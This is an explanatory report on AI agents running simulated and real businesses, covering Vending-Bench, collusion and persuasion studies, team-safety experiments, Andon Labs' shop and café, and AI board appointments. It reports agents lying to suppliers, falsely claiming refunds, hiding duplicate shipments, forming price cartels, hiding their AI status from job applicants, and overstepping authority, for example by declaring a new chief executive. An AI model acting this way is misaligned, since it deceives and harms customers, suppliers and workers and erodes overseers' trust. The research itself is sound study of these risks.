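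The first version of *Vending-Bench* (2025) mainly tested whether a model could keep running a vending machine business over a long period. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine, announced that it was closing the business, and then sent emails protesting "unauthorized fees" when the daily charge continued.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries run late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The instructions make profit the agent's primary goal and its year-end bank balance the only measure of success. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

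Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | not in these games | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | not in these games | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its earlier Arena games |
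| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never colluded |

The averages come from only a few runs. Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $2,000 for Opus 5, so the model's lead over the next two may be due to chance.

### Lies, refunds and cartels

Models often misremember prices. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. In another run, after failing to get a discount on a soda it was buying for $1.35, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and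 the competitor matched the invented price. Grok 4.7 received some shipments twice and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide this.

Customers who asked for refunds often got nothing. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Its instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance, and in its review of the year it listed refund avoidance as a success, as the fan site Claude World reports. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

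Price-fixing was common in the Arena. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus. Management replied to every report that it might or might not act, and it never did.

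Opus soon did worse. TechRepublic reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Broken truces are good for customers, because a cartel whose members cheat each other cannot keep prices high for long. Customers would pay more if the agents kept their truces.

Some models colluded after describing collusion as wrong. In its reasoning, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate that competitor's prices. In another Andon Labs simulation, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would appear about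 one time in ten.

Misconduct did not reliably increase profits. Fable 5 lied and colluded but earned less than Claude Opus 4.7, and finished last of three in the Arena. Opus 4.8, released in May, deceived much less and made lower profits. Its honesty may not be the reason, because Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and often left its machine mostly empty. Hendrycks's argument that competition will spread dishonest agents requires dishonesty to give them an advantage, and GPT-6 Astra's first place is evidence that a skilled agent can win without being dishonest.

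### High prices without a cartel

Agents can also keep prices high without proposing anything to each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in charge of two competing products. In each of 300 rounds, each agent set a price, then saw the other's price and its own sales. The agents could write notes for themselves to use later but could not communicate with each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

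In the standard form of this market, each unit costs the seller $1. Economists expect two sellers who each maximise their own profit to charge about $1.47, the competitive price. They expect a single owner of both products to charge about $1.92 and earn about 50% more profit in total. The GPT-4 agents consistently settled above the competitive price. In their notes, the agents expressed concern about starting a price war, and Fish and colleagues found that this concern helped to keep prices up.

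Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected the prices they set. Prices were higher when the agents were told not to do anything that would undermine profitability than when they were reminded that a lower price usually sells more. A manager could write either instruction in good faith without realising that it affects whether customers overpay.

The main experiments had two sellers and a fixed formula for demand, whereas in a real market a newcomer could undercut them both. But the pattern is not limited to GPT-4. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simpler learning programs arrived at high prices without communicating, and firms run by language models divided products between them by specialising.

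Unlike the landlords who used RealPage, these agents pooled no confidential data, so restricting such data would not help. Competition law mainly punishes agreements, and the agents made none.

### Training a model to sell

The agents in these tests used models without further training. A firm could also train a model on its sales results, so that it produces more of whatever sells. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The models wrote competing pitches for a product, and another language model, playing customers with different backgrounds, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models to write pitches more like the winning ones.

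In the headline result, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. El and Zou ran similar contests for votes and for attention on social media:

| Setting | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

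These are relative increases, so if 50 pitches in 1,000 had been deceptive before training, a 14% increase would bring the number to 57. Deception rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

Deception became more common in El and Zou's experiment because the training rewarded whatever persuaded the customers, though they did not intend to reward deception. This is the mechanism Hendrycks described, at a small scale. The simulated customers chose from the pitch alone and never received the product, so a false claim had no later consequences. Real customers return goods and write bad reviews, and a firm that trained its model on sales minus returns might get a more honest one. The experiment is a better guide to markets where buyers cannot easily judge what they bought, such as insurance or financial advice.

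### People who would rather not ask

A dishonest agent may also be doing what its owner hoped for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people roll a die and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When others delegated the reporting to a machine, their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

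| Who reports the roll | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person | about 95% |
| A machine that follows explicit rules from the person | about 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples the person picks | about 50% |
| A machine with a goal that the person sets between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

Someone who cheats by writing rules for a machine has to state that a one should be reported as a six, while someone who moves a slider towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to lie. A manager who gives an AI agent a profit target may likewise never have to write anything incriminating, whereas DuPont's lawyer had to teach employees what not to write down.

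Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for human agents and for language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human agents carried out fewer than half of the fully dishonest instructions, while the models carried out most of them. The results were similar in a second task, in which agents reported income for tax. Explicit bans on misreporting made the models less likely to follow dishonest instructions but usually did not eliminate cheating. General appeals to honesty reduced it less than bans that named the specific act.

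The stakes were small, and newer models may refuse more often. An employee with a family to support may be more obedient than a participant in an experiment. The result still matters for firms that replace staff with agents, because human refusals were already a weak restraint at DuPont and refusals by these models were a weaker restraint.

### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

A large firm would probably use many agents, each doing part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same Claude model. In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of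 cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. No program could treat 27 of them within a budget of $1,000 per patient, because treating those 27 and nobody else costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The budget pays for at most 14 treatments, enough for half of the cases. The finished program therefore shows how the agents weighed safety against cost.

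Each team had a manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, which could not contact each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

Greater capability did not always widen the gap. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and most of the popular articles were misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from the same team's record on other work.

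Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they discovered less often that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to explain the problem away, ignore it or leave it to another agent.

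Across all five models, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams. The gap fell to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. This is strong evidence but not proof, because another Claude model identified the behaviours by reading transcripts, and it already knew how each run had ended. In the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

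Srinivasan and colleagues gave the teams a group chat, had agents review each other's work, and told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems, but none of these changes reliably closed the gap. Combining two other measures worked best. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with responsibility for the final result and permission to change anyone's code.

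The safety lead and the document seem to work differently. The safety lead made it more likely that the agents tested and repaired the program. The document hardly affected testing, but apparently made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. In a third experiment, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for disreputable projects such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' ethical scores above a single agent's.

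The safety lead knows about the danger and has the authority to act on it, which DuPont's scientists lacked. A firm could give that role to a person, though Srinivasan and colleagues tested only AI agents, all of them Claude models.

### When agents refuse

Models also turn down profitable misconduct. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in the September tests and rejected it every time. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that whether Fable 5 refuses an act depends on how easily someone could detect it, since a quiet cartel is harder to spot than a false insurance claim.

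The reasons models give for refusing have also changed. Andon Labs reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, rejected collusion on ethical grounds, whereas Opus 4.8 more often mentioned the risk of punishment. As in the PocketOS case, a model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its choice. But if the risk of punishment is what stops an agent, it will restrain itself only where detection is likely, and such restraint might not have prevented pollution like DuPont's.

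Training can change a model's behavior quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it is allowed to work on. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Claude's record on collusion improved as sharply between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

Improvements do not always last, however. Andon Labs found no deceptive negotiation in Opus 4.8, but found it again in Fable 5 less than two weeks later. It had not seen any GPT model lie to suppliers, including GPT-6 Astra, until it tested GPT-6 Sol. A firm that moves to a new or cheaper model may get an agent that treats suppliers differently, even if the firm's instructions stay the same. GPT-6 Sol costs $104 for a simulated year, compared with $810 for Astra, so firms have an obvious reason to switch.

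### From simulations to real businesses

These results may not carry over to real companies, partly because models often recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5's reasoning justified skipping a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent may behave worse in a test than it would with real customers if it treats the test as a game, or better if it expects someone to be watching. Opus 4.8 reasoned that it could accept one price agreement because the simulation allowed competitors to send messages, but turned down another because it was probably against the rules.

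Real businesses are also harder to run. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up businesses and try to make a profit with real money. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses on its website had together made 12 sales and lost $2,742. The AI shopkeeper in Project Vend, an experiment in Anthropic's office, also lost money at first, after employees talked it into selling below cost. Even in simulations, simple software can outperform agents. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents run vending machines at several sites and pay for every restocking visit. Four out of five did worse than a program with fixed rules for managing stock.

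An agent that cannot attract customers has little opportunity to overcharge them, but its losses may push it toward other misconduct. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents, many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools agents choose, and that the available ways to recover often included harmful ones, such as activity on the dark web. Vending-Bench may therefore miss some misconduct because it gives agents a business that a competent model can run at a profit.

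### Whose aims the agents served

The agents' behavior in these experiments looks much more like following instructions too literally than like rebellion. They mostly did not hide money from their owners, spend it on something else or resist orders to stop, as an AI that had escaped its owner's aims might. They deceived suppliers, customers and rivals, but the proceeds went into the account that their instructions told them to fill. In Srinivasan's teams, the agents tended to stick to their assigned parts even when the whole program was dangerous.

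An agent that follows its instructions literally can still hurt the owner. A real company could be prosecuted for a cartel and lose suppliers who discovered the lies, but the simulated year ends before most of these consequences would occur. The test measures success by the balance on the last day, which leaves out much of what a sensible owner would care about. The owner could fix some of this by forbidding particular acts and measuring profit over a longer period.

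Other owners may want exactly what the agents did. In the die-rolling experiment, the people who moved the slider towards profit mostly got the dishonest reports that this choice encouraged. An agent that does what such an owner wants is neither out of control nor too literal, and the people harmed are outside the firm, as DuPont's neighbours were. Giving the owner more control over the agent would not protect those people.

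The experiments are weaker evidence against the influence-seeking systems Christiano fears. Such a system would also try to maximise its balance in Vending-Bench, so its score would not distinguish it from an obedient one. A more informative test would let an agent gain something at its owner's expense, or have the owner order it to give up a profitable business halfway through the year.

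## Shops and cafés run by AI agents

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses, starting in 2025 with a small shop inside an Anthropic office. In April 2026 it opened a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agent running the first shop had to ask a person before it bought anything, while those running the boutique and café could spend money and hire staff. People at Andon Labs and Anthropic were involved behind the scenes throughout, and it is often unclear how much of the managing they did.

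### Project Vend's first shop

The shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, what to charge and how to answer customers, who messaged it on Slack. Anthropic explains that Claudius could search the web, keep notes and change prices, but could not send real emails. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop when Claudius asked and posed as its wholesaler.

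The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, employees started ordering them, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It gave discount codes to many people who asked. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced it would end the discounts, then resumed them within days.

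On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with a woman at Andon Labs who did not exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic does not know what caused this behavior. The episode did little harm among people who knew it was an experiment, but suppliers or employees who believed such messages could have lost time and money.

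Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to give customers what they asked for.

### An AI chief executive for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, keep records of customers and suppliers, and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that it would have to check with a person before each purchase.

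One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Prices rose and waits became longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Weekly losses became rare, and the business added machines in New York and London. The improvement was partly due to the customers, Anthropic employees who had begun to tire of pressing for bargains.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it refused more than 100. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. Anthropic thinks the business may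 have started to make money despite its CEO.

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, as the copies in Patel's imagined Google might.

Neither agent recognised that a proposed onion contract was illegal. An engineer asked to fix a price for onions he would buy in January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. An American law from 1958 bans such contracts for onions, and Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee mentioned the law. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

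Claudius also announced a new chief executive, though it had no authority to appoint one. During a vote on a name for the AI CEO, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for that name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius declared that Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO. The people overseeing the project put Cash back in charge, which was easy because they were watching and the new chief executive was a colleague playing a prank.

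Outsiders did more damage when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test Claudius in their newsroom. The journalists talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

### A boutique with a bank card

Andon Labs gave its next agent much more freedom. The company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. They put $100,000 in a bank account, gave a debit card to an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. The New York Times described the result in an article that The Star reprinted as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna found painters, designed a logo, chose the stock and hired the staff.

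Andon Market opened on 10 April with a stock that included many candles and four copies of a book about mushrooms. There were no price tags, so customers had to ask Luna, the AI agent running the shop, for prices by telephone. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. It also failed to schedule staff properly around the opening, and a later mix-up closed the shop for three days.

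Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants remotely and hired three people. It didn't tell applicants that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. An applicant could therefore be interviewed without knowing that their boss would be an AI.

Luna paid a male clerk $24 an hour and two women $22, with no health benefits. When the Times asked why the man earned more, Luna answered that he had more experience. This may be true, but as in the PocketOS case, the model's own explanation is weak evidence.

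Luna can view still images from a security camera in the shop. After seeing an employee use a phone during a slow hour, it changed the staff handbook to restrict phone use, according to Success and Claw Times. Petersson told NBC News that this felt "dystopian". A human manager might have done the same, but would more likely have noticed that the shop was empty. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also lists false statements by Luna and a mistaken attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan.

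The shop's losses are probably larger than the published figures. In April the Times reported a loss of $13,000. Around then, Good Morning America reported that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 of goods. The difference is also $13,000, so the reported loss apparently left out rent and wages, although it also counted the unsold stock as worthless. By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Five months' rent alone would have cost $37,500, which leaves very little for stock, wages and the AI itself. Andon Labs must therefore have paid some of the bills separately, unless sales were much better than visitors' accounts suggest.

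### How Andon Market dismissed a worker

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee. The company believed this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and customers sometimes found the shop closed for hours.

Luna had written rules for this. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). But the handbook had dropped out of the agent's memory. For months Luna issued lesser warnings and arranged more training without taking any contractual step, as Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, reported. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that Luna at first recommended only a formal warning. Together, the accounts give this sequence:

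| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Write the rules on lateness | Luna |
| Decide that the lateness needed action | Andon Labs |
| Look up the rules | Luna, after Andon Labs told it to |
| Recommend a formal warning | Luna |
| Point out that the worker had already had warnings | Andon Labs |
| Recommend dismissal | Luna, after more prompting |
| Review the recommendation | Andon Labs |
| Carry out the dismissal | Andon Labs |

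Andon Labs, which owns the shop, also gave Luna a fairly strong hint by asking it to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna said a conversation would be the best way to break the news, and Pirate Wires (2026) reports that a person had that conversation with the employee.

Andon Labs, the worker's legal employer, had formal authority over the job and seems to have had most of the real authority too. The company chose when to raise the matter, supplied a fact that Luna lacked and kept pursuing the matter after Luna proposed a milder step. If Luna had insisted on a written warning, Andon Labs might have accepted it, and the agent would then have had real authority over the outcome, but nobody tested this.

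At Andon Market, people raised the case and the AI then recommended dismissal, which is almost the reverse of what happened at Uber, where software flagged drivers and people signed off. Laws on automated dismissal mainly guard against a person who approves whatever the software proposes. They do less about an employer that already wants to dismiss someone and can say afterwards that the AI recommended it. Andon Labs did not hide its role, but another employer might. The company's review of the recommendation was also a weak check, because the company had prompted it.

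Andon Labs acknowledged that it had needed to remind Luna to act. But it said that people intervene only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Keeping a worker who is often late is neither illegal nor unethical, and in this case people stepped in because the agent was managing badly.

The company replayed the case with other models and found that the most advanced ones would also have dismissed the worker, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays began with the same prompts, they show only what a model recommends after someone points out the problem, not whether it would have found the problem itself.

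Petersson said a human boss would have acted much sooner, so the case is not evidence that AI managers are harsher than people. He still worries that they will become harsher, because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. The worry is reasonable, because a firm can't infer from one model's conduct how the next will treat its staff. Claude models refused refunds and organised cartels in Vending-Bench, while Luna tolerated months of lateness. Barmann (2026) reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna quickly recommended a candidate for the vacancy who had missed the first interview and may have lacked the right experience.

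### The café in Stockholm

The café's agent, Mona, first ran on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs told it to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor tables. People made the coffee and took instructions over Slack.

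Mona also hired competently. Its job advertisement said in the first line that an AI was doing the hiring. About 30 people applied, some with PhDs, and Mona chose a man who had made coffee for four years.

Ordering went much worse. Mona bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff. In one week it ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them (Willison 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, based on Andon Labs' description).

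Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed these mistakes on the limited amount of text the model could work with at once. When an old order dropped out of that text, Mona could no longer take it into account. A spreadsheet of past orders might have prevented some of the mistakes, as better stock records helped Claudius. But forgetting past orders does not explain why Mona ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

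Some of the burden fell on outsiders. Mona's application to the Swedish police for outdoor seating included an invented sketch of a street it had never seen, and Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* objects that officials had to spend time on the application. Neither the officials nor the suppliers had volunteered for an experiment. This burden is small, but it could grow if thousands of agents sent careless applications and orders because sending them costs almost nothing.

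By early May, the café had taken in about $5,700 since opening in mid-April, and less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). In June, the café's own figures, displayed on a wall screen, showed 18,486 kronor left of an initial 300,000 (about $28,000), according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Other reports put the original budget at $21,000, but by either figure most of the money was gone within three months.

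Andon Labs had by then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Employees had no say in the change, which altered how the agent behaved towards them. A barista said it had become more of a busybody, checking the stock down to the box and asking why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. The new model had not fixed the ordering. On the day of the reporter's visit, Mona had ordered no cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody was there to let the driver in.

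The café still made no profit in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. In its first weeks, the café had taken in more than $200 a day. Unless the typical customer now spends over $20, sales have fallen, probably because the novelty has worn off.

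### Whether people would have done better

Anthropic's office shop is a comparatively easy business for an agent to run. Its customers work in the building and tell the agent what they want, and other people stock the machine. By the end of 2025, the shop rarely had a losing week.

The boutique and the café are harder to run, because a shop on a public street has to work out what strangers will buy and have somebody there to sell it. Backlund said in April that Luna could do each of these tasks separately but might lack something "more strategic". An SFGate reporter who visited in September had to explain to Luna that an Olipop was a soda, not a lollipop, before he could buy one, because the clerk next to him was not allowed to make the sale.

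None of these trials included a comparison shop run by a person with the same money, so nobody knows how much of the loss was the agents' fault. New shops often lose money, and SFist (2026) reported when Andon Market opened that its founders did not expect it to be lucrative. An experienced shopkeeper might also have struggled with a rent of $7,500 a month. The agents' specific mistakes are more revealing than the losses, because most human managers would have remembered how many gloves they had bought and noticed that the kitchen had no stove.

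The models have also improved since the trials. Some of these failures came from poor memory and missing tools, which developers can fix, as the second phase of Project Vend showed. The trials are therefore better evidence of what agents could do in 2025 and 2026 than of what later agents will be able to do. But they are evidence against the idea that a business can already save money by replacing its manager with an AI. On many days the AI cost as much as most or all of the café's revenue, though a café with ten customers could not have afforded a human manager either.

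### Clerks who know more than the manager

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the person who knows most about a project often decides what happens to it, even if someone else has the right to decide. In the cases of RealPage and Amazon's warehouses, the software or the people configuring it had information that the staff lacked. At Andon Market, the clerks know more than Luna because they see the shop directly, while Luna sees only photographs and messages.

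One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that "it's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. The worker whom Andon Labs later dismissed had gone out to buy snacks on the company card after Luna first approved and then forbade the trip.

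A warehouse scanner that counts items is much simpler than Luna, but it gives an employer more control over workers because its counts lead automatically to warnings. Luna can write a strict handbook, but it has trouble finding out whether anyone obeys the rules and, as the dismissal showed, remembering to act when they don't. More cameras and a better memory would give the employer more control even if Luna's judgement did not improve.

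The agents had real authority over hiring. They wrote the advertisements, interviewed applicants, chose whom to hire, and set hours and pay. Andon Labs seems to have mostly accepted their hiring choices. An applicant whom Luna rejected in April would have had little reason to think that a person had looked at the decision.

Employees disagree about what it is like to work for an AI. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews quotes workers who called the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Andon Labs guarantees their pay and legal protections, so they don't depend on Luna the way most employees depend on a manager.

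### Help from behind the scenes

According to Fortune (2026), Petersson says these businesses have no human "decision-makers". Andon Labs also says that no worker's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Both statements can be true only if a person who can overrule the agent doesn't count as a decision-maker. SFGate's reporter thought people had to rubber-stamp every decision Luna made, which is more human involvement than Andon Labs has described.

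Much of the human help would be normal in any company. Owners sign leases, and employees stack shelves. Andon Labs also has a staff member living near the café who handles the till and technical problems, as a chain might for its branches. People's corrections to the agents' judgement matter more. Without them, the agents would have signed an onion contract that was illegal under a 1958 law, accepted a prankster as chief executive after a false election, and gone on employing a worker whose lateness left the shop closed. The sums were small, but a larger firm could not rely on a colleague happening to know the relevant law.

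Andon Labs also helped by providing money. An ordinary café that lost more than nine-tenths of its capital in three months would probably have had to close or find a new manager. Mona kept its job because Andon Labs wanted to see what it would do. Since competition could not force out a bad manager, the survival of these businesses does not show whether AI managers can survive in a market.

Andon Labs also benefits from publicity about the trials. *Andon Labs*, a page from its start-up investor Y Combinator, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Backlund told Observer that the company uses the shop to improve its tests of AI. Barmann called the shop a marketing tool and admitted that his own article was helping. Andon Labs has published many embarrassing details, which makes its accounts more credible, but some of them, such as the 120 eggs in a café without a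 stove, also make good publicity. The details did not fully support its headline about the first AI boss to fire a human. The visits by outside reporters are therefore better evidence of how the businesses were doing.

In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for a research preview of Pion, the system it uses to run its own businesses. Pion gives agents access to email, telephones and banking. An owner who hands a business to an agent on Pion may not have a team to read the agent's messages and ask it to search its memory. Without one, the owner would learn that the agent had forgotten a policy only from an employee, a customer or the bank balance.

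## AI as director or chief executive, and what company law allows

The agents that ran Andon Labs' shops held no office in any company. Some firms have instead named an AI system as a director or chief executive, while people kept making most of the decisions. Formally, a director has a vote at board meetings, and a chief executive has the powers the board delegates. But an AI system with neither a vote nor delegated powers can still influence a company if the directors usually follow its advice.

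### Four AI appointments

| System | Company | Title | Vote on the board | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL (2014) | Deep Knowledge Ventures, Hong Kong | Board member | No | The directors |
| Tang Yu (2022) | A unit of NetDragon, China | Rotating chief executive | None announced | The unit's board and its parent company |
| Aiden Insight (2024) | International Holding Company (IHC), Abu Dhabi | Board observer | No | The directors |
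| SKAI (2025) | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan | Independent director | Yes, one of eight | The other directors and the government |

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm, used a program called VITAL to assess biotechnology companies. The program weighed 50 factors using a fairly simple method, without machine learning. News reports in 2014 said that VITAL would vote on investments, although Hong Kong law did not allow software to be a director. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, said in 2017 that VITAL was only an observer, but that the board had agreed not to invest in a company without VITAL's support. If the directors kept to that agreement, VITAL could block any investment, which it could not have done with a single vote. The directors could drop the agreement whenever they liked, and by 2019 the firm no longer used VITAL.

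NetDragon, a games company, gave the title of chief executive to Tang Yu, a virtual character. Romanova (2025), in *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, places the post at a subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon Websoft. NetDragon described Tang Yu partly as a tool for analysing data and supporting decisions. The company does not seem to have published a list of decisions that Tang Yu could make alone, so it is hard to judge the character's authority from the title.

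IHC took a more modest step and created a post for an AI board observer, Aiden Insight, which the technology company G42 developed. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), by the law firm Unicase, explains that Aiden follows board discussions as they happen and offers data and recommendations, which the directors may ignore.

### SKAI's vote

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, manages about $88 billion of state assets, including railways, power stations and uranium mines. Its *First in the Region* (2025) announced that SKAI, an AI system, would sit on the fund's board as an independent director with voting rights.

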